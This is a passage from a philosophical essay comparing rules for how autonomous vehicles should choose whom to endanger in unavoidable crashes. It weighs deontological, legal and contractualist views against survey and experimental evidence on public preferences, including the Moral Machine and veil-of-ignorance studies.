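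Foot's own view creates a problem for the rights reading. She thought the driver of a runaway trolley would kill whichever people he ran over, so he faced a conflict between negative duties and should kill as few as possible. A vehicle that brakes into two cyclists also kills them. If it is in the same position as Foot's driver, it should turn towards the bystander. Hübner and White answer that an algorithm's designer is more like an outsider standing at a switch. This is hard to accept, because the manufacturer built the car and put it on the road, and the outsider had no such part in creating the danger from the trolley.

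It is also unclear what "no action" means for a moving car. In a case that the German jurist Harro Otto raised in the early 1970s, a pedestrian steps in front of a car while a motorcyclist is following too closely. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will die, and if it doesn't, the pedestrian will. If no action means carrying on at the same speed, the motorcyclist counts as uninvolved, so the car must not brake, which can't be right. A designer could make braking the default, but that default would come from driving norms, not from the difference between acting and doing nothing.

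### Safe spaces

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, starts from those norms and holds that the vehicle should brake and stay in its lane, even if that means steering round a bend. It should leave the lane only if doing so puts nobody else at more than a negligible risk. Lawlor grants for the sake of argument that a bystander should turn the trolley, but argues that roads are different because people need places where they can count on being safe.

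In one of Lawlor's cases, six adults run across a road in front of a car while a seventh stays on the pavement. The first runner has reached the empty far lane, but the five behind her are still in the car's way. The car can hit the five, the woman in the far lane or the person on the pavement. Steering onto the pavement seems clearly worse than steering into the far lane, although either would kill one person. Lawlor explains this by treating the pavement as a safe space. He then argues that the woman is in a safe space too, because she isn't anywhere she shouldn't be. If cars swerved to save the larger number, the five could cause her death by following her across the road.

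A safe space limits what the vehicle may do but does not require the vehicle to defend it. For example, an autonomous car should not endanger its own passenger by driving into the path of a stray car to stop it from hitting people on the pavement. Lawlor counts the inside of a car as a safe space for a passenger who has done nothing wrong, so the vehicle in WALL brakes.

Lawlor bases the rule on who is responsible for whose safety, not on who is to blame. If a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, a car may have to choose between hitting the motorcycle and swerving into a cyclist in the cycle lane. The passenger is as innocent as the cyclist, but for Lawlor the motorcyclist is responsible for the passenger's safety, while the car is responsible for not endangering the cyclist. The same approach resolves Otto's case. Drivers must leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes,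 so the car may brake for the pedestrian.

However, the idea of a safe space doesn't always support braking. If the cyclists in PAVEMENT are riding lawfully, they too are where they are entitled to be, so the vehicle will enter someone's safe space whichever way it goes. Lawlor can reply that the norm against driving onto the pavement is stronger than the norm against leaving one's lane. That would justify protecting the bystander, but in EQUAL the two people may be equally entitled to be where they are, and the main reason to brake is then that braking is predictable.

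Small risks are a more serious difficulty. Lawlor considers a car with five passengers and a truck in its path. If the car doesn't swerve, there is a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1% chance of dying. Lawlor thinks the car should not swerve, because 1% is far from negligible. The expected number of deaths is 1.8 if the car doesn't swerve and 0.01 if it does.

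Lawlor compares the swerve to saving five patients through a medical procedure on a healthy man who hasn't consented and has a 1% chance of dying from it. A surgeon may not do this, but the surgeon needs the man's body, whereas the swerve doesn't depend on the pedestrian being there and would turn out better if the pavement were empty. Lawlor's limit would also keep a car out of the apparently empty lane in the earlier example, where there was a 1 in 20 chance of an unseen motorcyclist. With imperfect sensors, the limit could come close to Héder's ban on swerving.

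### Making those responsible bear the risk

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that responsibility for the danger should count in deciding who bears the risk. In one case, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer into a man on the footpath. The students are liable to the harm, meaning they have lost their right against it, although they don't deserve to die. The driver should therefore not steer towards the man, even to save three lives.

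Kauppinen then replaces the students with marathon runners whom a misleading sign has sent onto an open road. People are responsible for a danger only if they could have foreseen a non-negligible risk, acted voluntarily and had a reasonable alternative. The runners could not have known that they were creating a danger, so they keep their rights. Since a man walking nearby has equally strong rights, Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards him to violate as few rights as possible.

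A design based on rights can send a vehicle onto the pavement. If the cyclists in PAVEMENT have done nothing to make themselves liable, they have the same rights as the bystander, and Kauppinen's principles favour the bystander's death over theirs. A person can believe that rights limit harm minimisation and still deny that being on the pavement gives anyone a special right.

Kauppinen accepts that vehicles can't yet distinguish the students from the runners, and suggests that human drivers might have to take over in crowded places, even if this caused more accidents overall. Lawlor instead concludes that because a vehicle probably can't tell whether someone stepped, was blown or was pushed into the road, it should follow a rule that doesn't depend on which of these happened.

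Kauppinen does offer one default that doesn't require knowing what anyone was thinking. People who use a car choose an activity that can endanger others, so they should normally bear more of the risk than someone sunbathing in a park beside the road. Because a careful user is only slightly responsible, the car might still endanger the sunbather one time in five and the user the other four. Timmermann's lottery would use the same odds in WALL because there are four pedestrians and one passenger, but Kauppinen's odds would be the same with a single pedestrian. Kauppinen leaves open whether a human driver may refuse to sacrifice herself in such a case, but a programmer can't claim that permission because their own life isn't at stake.

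Kauppinen's position contradicts Lawlor's view that the passenger has done nothing to weaken their claim. Some passengers aren't liable even under Kauppinen's own conditions. A child in the back seat didn't choose the journey, and a disabled person may have had no reasonable alternative to the car. An identity-blind vehicle would still have to treat them like everyone else on board.

### What criminal law allows

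Section 34 of the German Criminal Code permits someone in danger to shift it onto another person only if the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed. On a strict reading, no number of lives outweighs one, because each life belongs to a different person and no one suffers the total loss. Someone whose brakes have failed therefore may not drive onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save themselves. By the same reasoning, the vehicle must brake in PAVEMENT, however many cyclists are ahead.

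The law is more permissive when the harms differ greatly in severity. People owe one another a limited duty of solidarity, which may require them to accept a minor injury to save a stranger's life. Under this principle, a vehicle could take a small risk of bruising someone in the next lane to avoid killing the person ahead. D'Amato and colleagues' principles don't allow this.

The law can also allow more leeway to someone who shifts a danger back to the people who carelessly caused it. If ten adults run into the road without looking, they have no right to have the car steer at an elderly cyclist instead just because there are more of them. This agrees with Kauppinen's verdict on the students, but the law still faces the same problem of judging fault.

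Sometimes the physical path of the danger doesn't show who should bear it. Suppose a car with failed brakes can save its passenger only by entering an emergency escape lane where two children are playing. On the rights reading, the children are uninvolved because they will be safe if the car stays out. But the lane exists for vehicles without brakes, so one can argue that the danger belongs there from the start. The car could then enter, although it would kill two people to save one. Most people will find that conclusion hard to accept, and it is harsh on the children if nobody warned them. Still, the case shows that rights on the road depend partly on how people have decided to use each part of it.

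### Weighing claims against each other

Some designs weigh the rights or interests of road users with no fixed limit. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Ethical Valence Theory, in which everyone near the vehicle has a claim to safety that grows stronger with the severity of the injury they face. Each person also has a "valence", a weight that reflects how much the public wants to protect people of their kind. A "moral profile" determines how the vehicle balances its passenger against everyone else.

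Evans and colleagues say that valences could reflect age or social and economic status, but they recognise that the German commission's rule would leave little more than categories such as cyclist and pedestrian. They give two examples of profiles:

- The risk-averse altruist protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passenger at severe risk.
- The threshold egoist protects the passenger unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

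The names "altruist" and "egoist" are misleading in WALL. When the pedestrians have a higher valence than the passenger, the altruist brakes because swerving puts the passenger at severe risk, and the egoist swerves because braking puts the pedestrians at severe risk. The profiles make more sense when one side faces only a moderate injury. But Evans and colleagues set the threshold for severe injury to a pedestrian at a change in speed of about 25 km/h, so in many fatal crashes both sides will be above it.

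The theory borrows Scanlon's idea that claims belong to individuals and can't be added together. But Scanlon tests principles, while this vehicle compares people's claims directly, and its designers have to decide beforehand which principle it should follow. Evans and colleagues describe the result as close to a form of act consequentialism with contractualist limits. The theory doesn't itself forbid steering at a bystander, whose protection depends on the valences and the profile that someone has chosen. De Moura later added this constraint with a rule that keeps vehicles off the pavement.

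### Can software follow Kant?

Engineers who try to program a "Kantian" vehicle usually make it stay on course. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) gave their "Deontological (Kant) Algorithm" a single instruction, never to change the intended route. They compared it with a utilitarian algorithm in a simulation where a braking car could hit a rigid barrier ahead or steer into a lane with up to four pedestrians. They scored each outcome by the severity of the predicted injuries and the number of people at risk, weighting severe injuries far more heavily than slight ones.

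With one person in the car, the total score over 15 runs, where lower is better, was 1,406 for the Kantian algorithm and 1,096 for the utilitarian one. The utilitarian total could not have been the higher one, because that algorithm always chose the option with the lower score. About nine-tenths of the difference comes from three runs in which the Kantian car hit the barrier even though the other lane was empty. No duty to other people requires that, and Lawlor would tell the car to swerve. The same algorithm would run the pedestrians over if they and the barrier changed places.

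In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a system on crash scenarios in which it could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. Under the utilitarian framework, the correct answer was whichever manoeuvre hit the fewest pedestrians. Under the Kantian framework, it was always to stay on course. The system learned this reliably, but a program that ignored the scenario and always stayed on course would have got every answer right, so the researchers use the Kantian result only to check that training was stable.

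Mbrice and colleagues also trained the utilitarian system on the preferences of two people from a college population who had never studied these ethical theories. With this feedback, the system chose the manoeuvre with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of the test scenarios, compared with 90.3% without it. They conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the system learned this preference.

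Another explanation is that the training with feedback went wrong. The system never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A reluctance to redirect harm might explain why the system swerved less often, but not why it would swerve right and never left. The experiment shows that human feedback can pull a system away from a specified rule, but it is weak evidence about what people value.

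Neither project captures Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims they could will as a universal law. A maxim includes both an action and its purpose. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) translates this principle into formal logic. The test is whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way. A false promise to repay a loan fails because nobody would believe such promises if everyone who needed money made them.

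An instruction to stay on course specifies an action but not the purpose behind it. The code would be the same whether the manufacturer wrote it out of respect for bystanders or to reduce legal costs. Olson similarly distinguishes reducing pollution out of duty from reducing it for public relations.

The universal-law test also doesn't clearly favour staying on course. If every vehicle turned onto the pavement to reduce deaths in crashes like PAVEMENT, deaths would probably still fall, so the maxim seems to pass. Even a selfish setting might pass, because in the earlier example of two colliding cars, protecting Johanna lowers her risk from 2/3 to 1/2 even when the other car protects its own occupants. A Kantian could reply that she would be safer still if nobody used the selfish setting, but that reply would require a stricter definition of an effective action than the one in Olson's test.

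Kant's other well-known principle forbids treating people merely as means. It explains why one may not push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, since his body would be used to stop it. It could also rule out accelerating into Keeling's skidding motorcyclist to deflect the motorcycle from a crowd. But a vehicle that turns onto the pavement to miss two cyclists doesn't use the bystander as a means, because the turn would save the cyclists even if the pavement were empty. To protect the bystander, a Kantian has to show that steering at someone can be wrong even when nobody is using them.

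### Can a contract produce a constraint?

The table compares these designs with three contract theories, shown in the last three rows. The comparison covers cases where nobody outside the vehicle is to blame for the danger.

| Approach | WALL | PAVEMENT | EQUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the uninvolved: rights reading | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Protect the uninvolved: claims reading | Swerve | Brake | Tie |
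| Lawlor's safe spaces | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Kauppinen's responsibility | Swerve, perhaps 4 times in 5 | Swerve | Tie |
| Strict reading of German necessity law | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Self-interest with equal chances | Swerve | Swerve | Tie |
| Leximin behind a veil | Brake | Swerve | Coin toss |
| Scanlon's test | Swerve | Depends on the bystander's objection | Any choice |

Several deontological designs and Héder's contractarian proposal lead to the stay-in-lane rule in these cases, but for different reasons, so they could disagree if the facts changed. If sensors became excellent and predictability turned out not to prevent crashes, Héder would have little reason to keep the rule, whereas Lawlor would still object to sending a car into someone's safe space.

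Hübner and White conclude from their criticism of Gogoll and Müller that contractarian reasoning in general can't protect uninvolved people. But contract theories can take into account more than people's chances of survival.

Contractualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grounds in people's equal moral status, starts from the moral assumption that everyone is owed a justification. That assumption doesn't include a right not to have a car steered at you, so a contractualist still has to derive that right or assume it.

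If the bystander can reasonably reject a rule only because it violates their rights, those rights already explain why the rule is wrong, and the contract is unnecessary. Suikkanen reports in *Contractualism* that critics have accused Scanlon's theory of being redundant in this way and of failing to justify familiar deontological distinctions. To answer them, a contractualist needs an objection to the rule that doesn't assume those rights.

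Kauppinen sketches an argument using Scanlon's account of the value of choice. People have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a real opportunity to avoid it. A pedestrian who runs across a motorway had such an opportunity, while a person who stayed on the pavement has already taken the safer option. The argument supports a constraint against endangering careful people to save reckless ones, without assuming any right in advance. It is less helpful in PAVEMENT, because the cyclists may have behaved just as carefully and had no separate path to use.

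Some philosophers doubt that Scanlon's theory can support stronger constraints than a consequentialist would adopt for their good effects. If the number of people can break a tie, the theory seems to permit killing one person to prevent several other killings. Defenders reply that duties hold between particular people. If a murderer is about to kill five people, their complaint is against the murderer, not against a person who refuses to kill someone else to save them. This reply works for the autonomous car that could block a stray vehicle. But in PAVEMENT, the same vehicle will kill either the cyclists or the bystander, so all three have a complaint against its manufacturer.

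People behind a veil of ignorance might also choose a constraint. Lawlor argues that it isn't irrational to prefer predictable vehicles, even if harm minimisation would save more lives on average. Cautious people might be safer because their fate would depend less on other people's recklessness, and anyone can decide to be cautious. Lawlor adds that the roads could become safer overall if this encouraged people to take care. Héder hopes for a similar effect but has no evidence that it would be large enough. The wish for a refuge from cars is a stronger reason for the constraint, and it could lead self-interested people to exempt bystanders.

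A constraint chosen for this reason raises people's risk of death by an amount that depends on how often such crashes happen. In the earlier example, exempting bystanders added 3 in a million to everyone's lifetime risk. If the crashes were a hundred times as common, it would add 3 in 10,000, and people behind the veil might reasonably give up the exemption. But a bystander's right would not become weaker merely because similar crashes happened elsewhere. Many believers in rights, including Kauppinen, allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, but such an exception depends on what is at stake in that emergency. A contract can therefore produce a constraint, but one that holds however common the crashes become seems to require a right that people have before they agree.

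Rights also depend on agreements. There may be a natural right not to be killed, but the boundary between a pavement and a road is a convention, so people have to decide where vehicles may go before a designer can say which spaces are safe.

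## What do people choose when they are asked?

A legislator who wanted a crash rule that people would accept could start by asking them what they would choose. Psychologists have been asking since 2015, and the answers vary with the role people imagine themselves in and the options the researchers offer.

### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys, run between June and November 2015, with a total of 1,928 American participants. The participants were recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers may not be typical of the population.

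In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 people, the researchers varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved and was already strong at five. WALL, with four pedestrians and one passenger, is close to that point.

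People were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. Those who pictured a family member still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But on a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between several crash algorithms. They gave the one that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for their own.

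The last two surveys suggest that people do not want the government to impose harm minimisation on everyone, although Gogoll and Müller thought that people caught in this sort of dilemma would. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked 376 people whether the law should enforce such sacrifices, average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the car would save ten lives. In the final survey, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying an unregulated autonomous vehicle and 21 for buying one that the government required to minimise casualties.

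This is good evidence that a mandate would have been unpopular in 2015. It is weaker evidence against Gogoll and Müller's argument, because the scenarios set passengers against pedestrians and the argument works best for collisions between cars. The researchers didn't ask people to compare a road where every car minimises harm with one where every car protects its occupants. They also warn that their results reflect opinion when the issue was new to the public, though the later surveys in Britain and Japan found a similar reluctance to buy cars with mandated settings.

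### The Moral Machine's forced choices

The Moral Machine website recorded 40 million decisions in ten languages from 2.3 million people in 233 countries or regions, according to Paulo and colleagues. Users saw drawings of unavoidable crashes and chose which of two outcomes the car should bring about in each.

The researchers varied nine features of the crashes, usually several at once, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They then estimated the influence of each feature across all the choices. For age, the measure is

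ΔPr = Pr(a young character is spared) − Pr(an old character is spared)

averaged over everything else in the scenarios. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, and women.

An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose four-fifths of users ignore age, and so spare the young character half the time, while the remaining fifth always spare the young one. The young character then survives in 60% of choices and the old one in 40%, which gives a ΔPr of 0.2. Most of these users want a car that ignores age, but ΔPr would be the same if every user leaned slightly towards the young and hardly anyone wanted such a car.

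Users also had no way to say that a feature shouldn't count. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, point out in a reply to two critics that anyone who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. But ignoring age takes some discipline when the only visible difference between two groups seems to be that one includes children, and it doesn't let people state a principle.

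### Offering a way to ignore identity

The critics, psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should choose between different groups (*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, 2020). About half the participants faced a forced choice like the Moral Machine's, and the others had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

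The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was a third option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for age, status, fitness and whether people were obeying the law.

"Treat equally" sounds pleasant and, unlike the other options, doesn't mention killing anyone. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore changed the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people chose a car that used only features of the situation, such as the number of people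 at risk, over one that also used age, gender and status.

Published accounts disagree about whether most people want a car to save the larger group. In the book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that when Bigman and Gray included equal treatment as an option, 81.6% of people still wanted to save as many lives as possible and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer thinks Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the figures, citing the supplementary data for Bigman and Gray's second study. If Hölzer is right, most people would not want a car to save the larger group merely because it was larger, and the best-known evidence of public support for harm minimisation would be based on a misreading.

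Hölzer is probably mistaken. Awad and colleagues, who compared the supplementary tables when they wrote their reply, state that equal treatment was the most frequent answer in the first study to every question except the one about saving many or few. Bigman and Gray describe lawfulness as the only substantial departure from those results in the second study. They could hardly have written this if support for equal treatment on the question of numbers had risen from less than half to 81.6%. This evidence is indirect, since the dispute is about one row of a table, but a recount of the public data would settle it. The likelier reading is that about four in five people want a car to save the larger group, and that most of them also want it to ignore who is in the group.

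The reply also fairly criticizes the wording, since one could equally describe the third option as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which fewer people would choose. When Bigman and Gray switched to their less pleasant wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

Awad and colleagues had some data that avoided this problem. After the Moral Machine's scenarios, users could set a slider for each of the nine features, with the midpoint meaning that the feature should not matter. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, although the same users' choices in the scenarios had favoured high-status characters. Most wanted cars to favour larger groups, people crossing legally, and the young. The sliders started at positions estimated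 from each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left them, but the pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the sliders that people had moved.

People readily give up a preference for doctors over homeless people when they can state a principle, but many keep a preference for the young. That preference was especially strong in the driving simulation in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, where participants had to hit one of two people on the road. About 90% saved a child over an adult or an elderly person, and 72% saved an adult over an elderly person. Participants had no impartial option, so the figures don't show how many would have taken one.

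### Is chance what people want?

Treating people equally might mean leaving the choice to chance. In 2021, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were less outraged by cars that killed at random than by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group, even when that group was not the one they favoured. The same year, Anja Bodenschatz, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz reported that people preferred random outcomes both in hypothetical dilemmas and in experiments where their decisions affected real payments. Both studies seem to support rules like the coin toss in EQUAL.

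Paulo and colleagues, who summarise these experiments, offer another explanation. People may have liked random choice only because it was the impartial option available to them. If they had been offered another rule that ignored personal characteristics, such as staying on course, they might have liked it just as much.

Evidence also suggests that people don't want a lottery when the groups differ in size. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, included a question about sending a lifeboat to five people or to one. The overwhelming majority of respondents sent it to the five, though some philosophers, including Taurek, would toss a coin. Many specialists feel the same way as the respondents about cars. In the interviews for *All things equal*, 17 experts on autonomous vehicles gave saving more lives as a reason for their view. One thought people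 would probably save 1,000 over one, and saw no strong reason to choose differently for two against one.

### Testing the impartial rules

To separate the wish for impartiality from the choice of a rule, Paulo and colleagues recruited 102 people through the online panel Prolific in November 2023. Each participant considered nine versions of a crash in which a car with failed brakes would kill one of two people. The two were a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. In each version, participants could choose to save either person or to follow an impartial rule, which was inaction (staying on course), random choice or alternation, depending on the version.

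Out of 918 answers, 68% were for the impartial option. The averages by rule and by type of victim were as follows.

| What the researchers varied | Version | Share choosing the impartial option |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Inaction | 76% |
| Rule | Random choice | 67% |
| Rule | Alternation | 61% |
| Victims | Man and woman | 90% |
| Victims | Doctor and homeless person | 74% |
| Victims | Child and elderly person | 41% |

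Inaction did significantly better than either of the other rules. Paulo and colleagues find this understandable, because a car that stays on course doesn't involve a deliberate decision to kill someone. That reason resembles the deontological view that redirecting a danger is worse than letting it continue, and it has little to do with impartiality.

However, each version offered participants only one impartial rule, beside two options that favoured somebody, so they never chose directly between inaction and a coin toss. The figures measure how many people preferred each rule to picking a victim by identity, not which rule they liked best. Someone who chose the impartial option every time would count equally in favour of all three.

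Every crash in the study also had one possible victim on each side, as in EQUAL, so the results don't show what people would choose when the numbers differ. Someone who prefers inaction when the numbers are equal may still want the car to swerve in WALL, and the answers Bigman and Gray collected suggest that many would. The 76% therefore does not support a general stay-in-lane rule.

With 102 participants, most of these percentages could easily be off by five to ten points. Some people may also have rejected the alternation option because it sounded like two deaths, since the published example mentions killing the doctor and killing the homeless person in the same sentence.

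The age result is the most striking because it reverses the majority Bigman and Gray found. The table compares the wording of the impartial option in the three studies.

| The impartial option | Ignore gender | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
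| Follow a particular impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Fewer people chose equal treatment as the option became more concrete, and the drop was much larger for age than for gender. The studies used different samples, so some of the difference may have other causes. But people who endorse equal treatment in general plausibly hesitate when they have to picture a car staying on course towards a child. In the last study, 59% of answers were for saving the child. The German and EU rules forbid a car from saving the child because of age, so the law may require more impartiality than most of the people it protects would want.

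### Choosing from behind a veil

All these participants knew who they were. Other researchers have tried to reproduce the veil of ignorance in an experiment, and their results are directly relevant to the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls.

In Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, participants considered a dilemma as if they might turn out to be any of the people in it before saying what should happen. The autonomous vehicle dilemma involved one passenger and nine pedestrians, and each participant imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger. After this exercise, people were more willing to require cars to save the larger number. They also made more utilitarian choices in a medical dilemma and when deciding which of two charities should receive a real donation. The researchers tested and rejected the explanation that the exercise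 worked merely by making people think about probabilities or other people's perspectives.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, defend a different version of the veil, in which participants have even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians. They object that a participant with a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian has a selfish reason to protect pedestrians. In their experiments with even odds, people again favoured saving more lives, and their moral judgements now agreed better with the choices they said they would make.

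Whether this is a fair criticism of Huang and colleagues depends on what the veil is for. In Harsanyi's model, people behind the veil are selfish and have an equal chance of being any of the ten people, which makes their chance of being a pedestrian nine in ten. With even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, a person has the same chance of survival whatever the car does, provided the crash will certainly kill either the passenger or all the pedestrians. People who still choose to save the larger group must therefore care about more than their own survival. Together, the two designs suggest that the veil can lead people to favour harm minimisation for both selfish and unselfish reasons.

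Neither design offered maximin as a separate choice, but *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) did. In its main experiment, 239 Italians considered a car with one passenger that could not stop for three pedestrians, two of them directly ahead. The participants chose between three unnamed manoeuvres based on each person's chance of survival.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Each pedestrian ahead | Third pedestrian | Expected survivors |
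|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| Save the most lives | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.98 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 2.08 |

The maximin option's expected number of survivors is much lower than that of the option that saves the most lives, and barely higher than that of protecting the passenger, though Bruno and colleagues describe it as just below the highest. Anyone who chose maximin accepted, on average, 0.9 extra deaths per crash so that nobody's chance of survival would fall below 0.38.

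Participants first saw the survival chances without knowing which belonged to the passenger and which to a pedestrian. They then learned which role each chance belonged to, but not which role was theirs. Finally, half learned that they were the passenger and half that they were one of the pedestrians ahead.

| What participants knew | Protect the passenger | Save the most lives | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
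| Survival chances only | 4% | 64% | 33% |
| Everyone's role but not their own | 6% | 52% | 42% |
| They were the passenger | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| They were a pedestrian ahead | 5% | 72% | 23% |

Behind the veil, people chose the manoeuvre that saved more lives about twice as often as people who knew they were the passenger, but less often than people who knew they were a pedestrian it would save. Bonnefon and colleagues mostly asked people to imagine being in the car, the perspective from which the veil makes the largest difference. In medical dilemmas, the veil's effect can disappear. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that answers to two test scenarios in the lifeboat survey were the same with and without a veil.

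A substantial minority chose maximin, more than Harsanyi's followers might expect. Following Rawls, Bruno and colleagues had predicted that maximin would be most popular when people knew least, but it gained support once the roles were visible. They suggest that adding even a simple label such as "pedestrian" to a number made people want to spread the risk more evenly.

In a smaller follow-up, 76 Italians recruited through social networks saw the questions in random order. This time, maximin was the most common choice behind both veils, chosen by 51% when the roles were hidden and 57% when they were visible. But some participants had imagined being a particular pedestrian before they went behind the veil, so they may have kept that role in mind. The first question in the main experiment avoids this problem, and participants there favoured saving more lives by roughly two to one.

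These results support Leben's rule less than the label "maximin" suggests. His argument needs a veil that hides how many people are in each position, but even when Bruno and colleagues hid the roles, participants could see four survival chances and work out the average. The option labelled maximin also gave everybody a reasonable chance of survival, which maximin often does not. Someone who picks a compromise that gives everyone at least a 0.38 chance may well reject maximin in WALL, where it gives each pedestrian a chance of only 0.05. People who pick the compromise may dislike unequal risks, or want to avoid any manoeuvre that amounts to choosing who dies.

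### What a survey can show about an agreement

Experiments can test contract theorists' predictions. Gogoll and Müller predict that self-interested people would welcome a mandate, Harsanyi's model predicts that people behind a veil would choose to save the most lives, and Leben predicts that they would choose maximin. When a third of participants choose differently from the majority under the same veil, it is harder to say that all reasonable people would pick the same rule.

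A theorist can reply that the people in a hypothetical agreement are idealised: they reason carefully and know that the result will bind them. Bruno and colleagues' participants spent an average of 13 minutes on the main experiment, were paid about €3, and knew that no real car would follow their answers. They also knew whether they owned a car. The reply is reasonable, but the theorist then has to show by argument which choice is rational. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the people who chose maximin as confused and then cite the others as evidence for harm minimisation.

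For Scanlon, how many people choose a rule matters less than the reasons people have for objecting to it. Surveys can help identify these reasons. De Freitas and Cikara's participants were outraged by deliberate discrimination even against groups they didn't favour, which suggests that people object to being singled out as well as to being at risk. The bystander in PAVEMENT needs roughly this kind of objection. But people who are outraged by a car that targets the elderly may not be equally outraged by one that steers at whoever is on the pavement.

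An opinion is not justified just because it is common. Hölzer warns against inferring how people ought to judge from how they do judge. Bigman and Gray similarly argue that if the Moral Machine had forced users to choose between black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted cars that discriminate by race on the road.

It may help to ask people about principles instead of individual crashes. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* follows a proposal by the philosopher Iason Gabriel to have people choose principles from behind a veil, partly because the public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large set of case-by-case choices. A crash rule is a standing policy, so asking about principles suits it better than showing people a series of drawings of crashes. People who choose to save the child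 in one crash after another may not realise they are voting for a rule under which old people are always the ones to die.

Even a large majority for a well-understood principle would not amount to consent. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a system that combines Moral Machine users' preferences into a single set of weights, uses them to score each possible outcome of a crash, and has the car choose the outcome with the highest score. Everyone on the road would be subject to these weights, including people who voted against them and people who never visited the website.

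In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, many people thought it right for a car to sacrifice its passenger and were glad for others to have such cars, but they would not buy one themselves and did not want the law to require the sacrifice. They approved of the rule but did not consent to be the passenger, and no one else could consent for them. A fair vote might still give the people who lost a reason to obey the result, but only because the vote was fair, since they never agreed to the rule.

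The problem is greatest for age, where the samples also include few elderly people, the group that most answers would sacrifice. The average participant was 37 in the study by Paulo and colleagues and 28 in Bruno and colleagues' main experiment. Almost all of the 59% of answers that favour the child over the elderly person therefore come from people who are decades away from old age.

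## How could a society choose one set of rules when the theories disagree?

A legislator who has studied the theories and the surveys still has several identity-blind rules to choose from. The table shows how six of them apply to the three cases, with the expected number of deaths in brackets. The equal lottery is a coin toss between the two manoeuvres.

| Rule | WALL | PAVEMENT | EQUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
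| Harm minimisation | Swerve (1.03) | Swerve (0.7) | Tie (0.7) |
| Leximin | Brake (3.81) | Swerve (0.7) | Tie (0.7) |
| Stay-in-lane | Brake (3.81) | Brake (1.6) | Brake (0.7) |
| Protect the uninvolved: rights reading | Brake (3.81) | Brake (1.6) | Brake (0.7) |
| Protect the uninvolved: claims reading | Swerve (1.03) | Brake (1.6) | Tie (0.7) |
| Equal lottery | Coin toss (2.42) | Coin toss (1.15) | Coin toss (0.7) |

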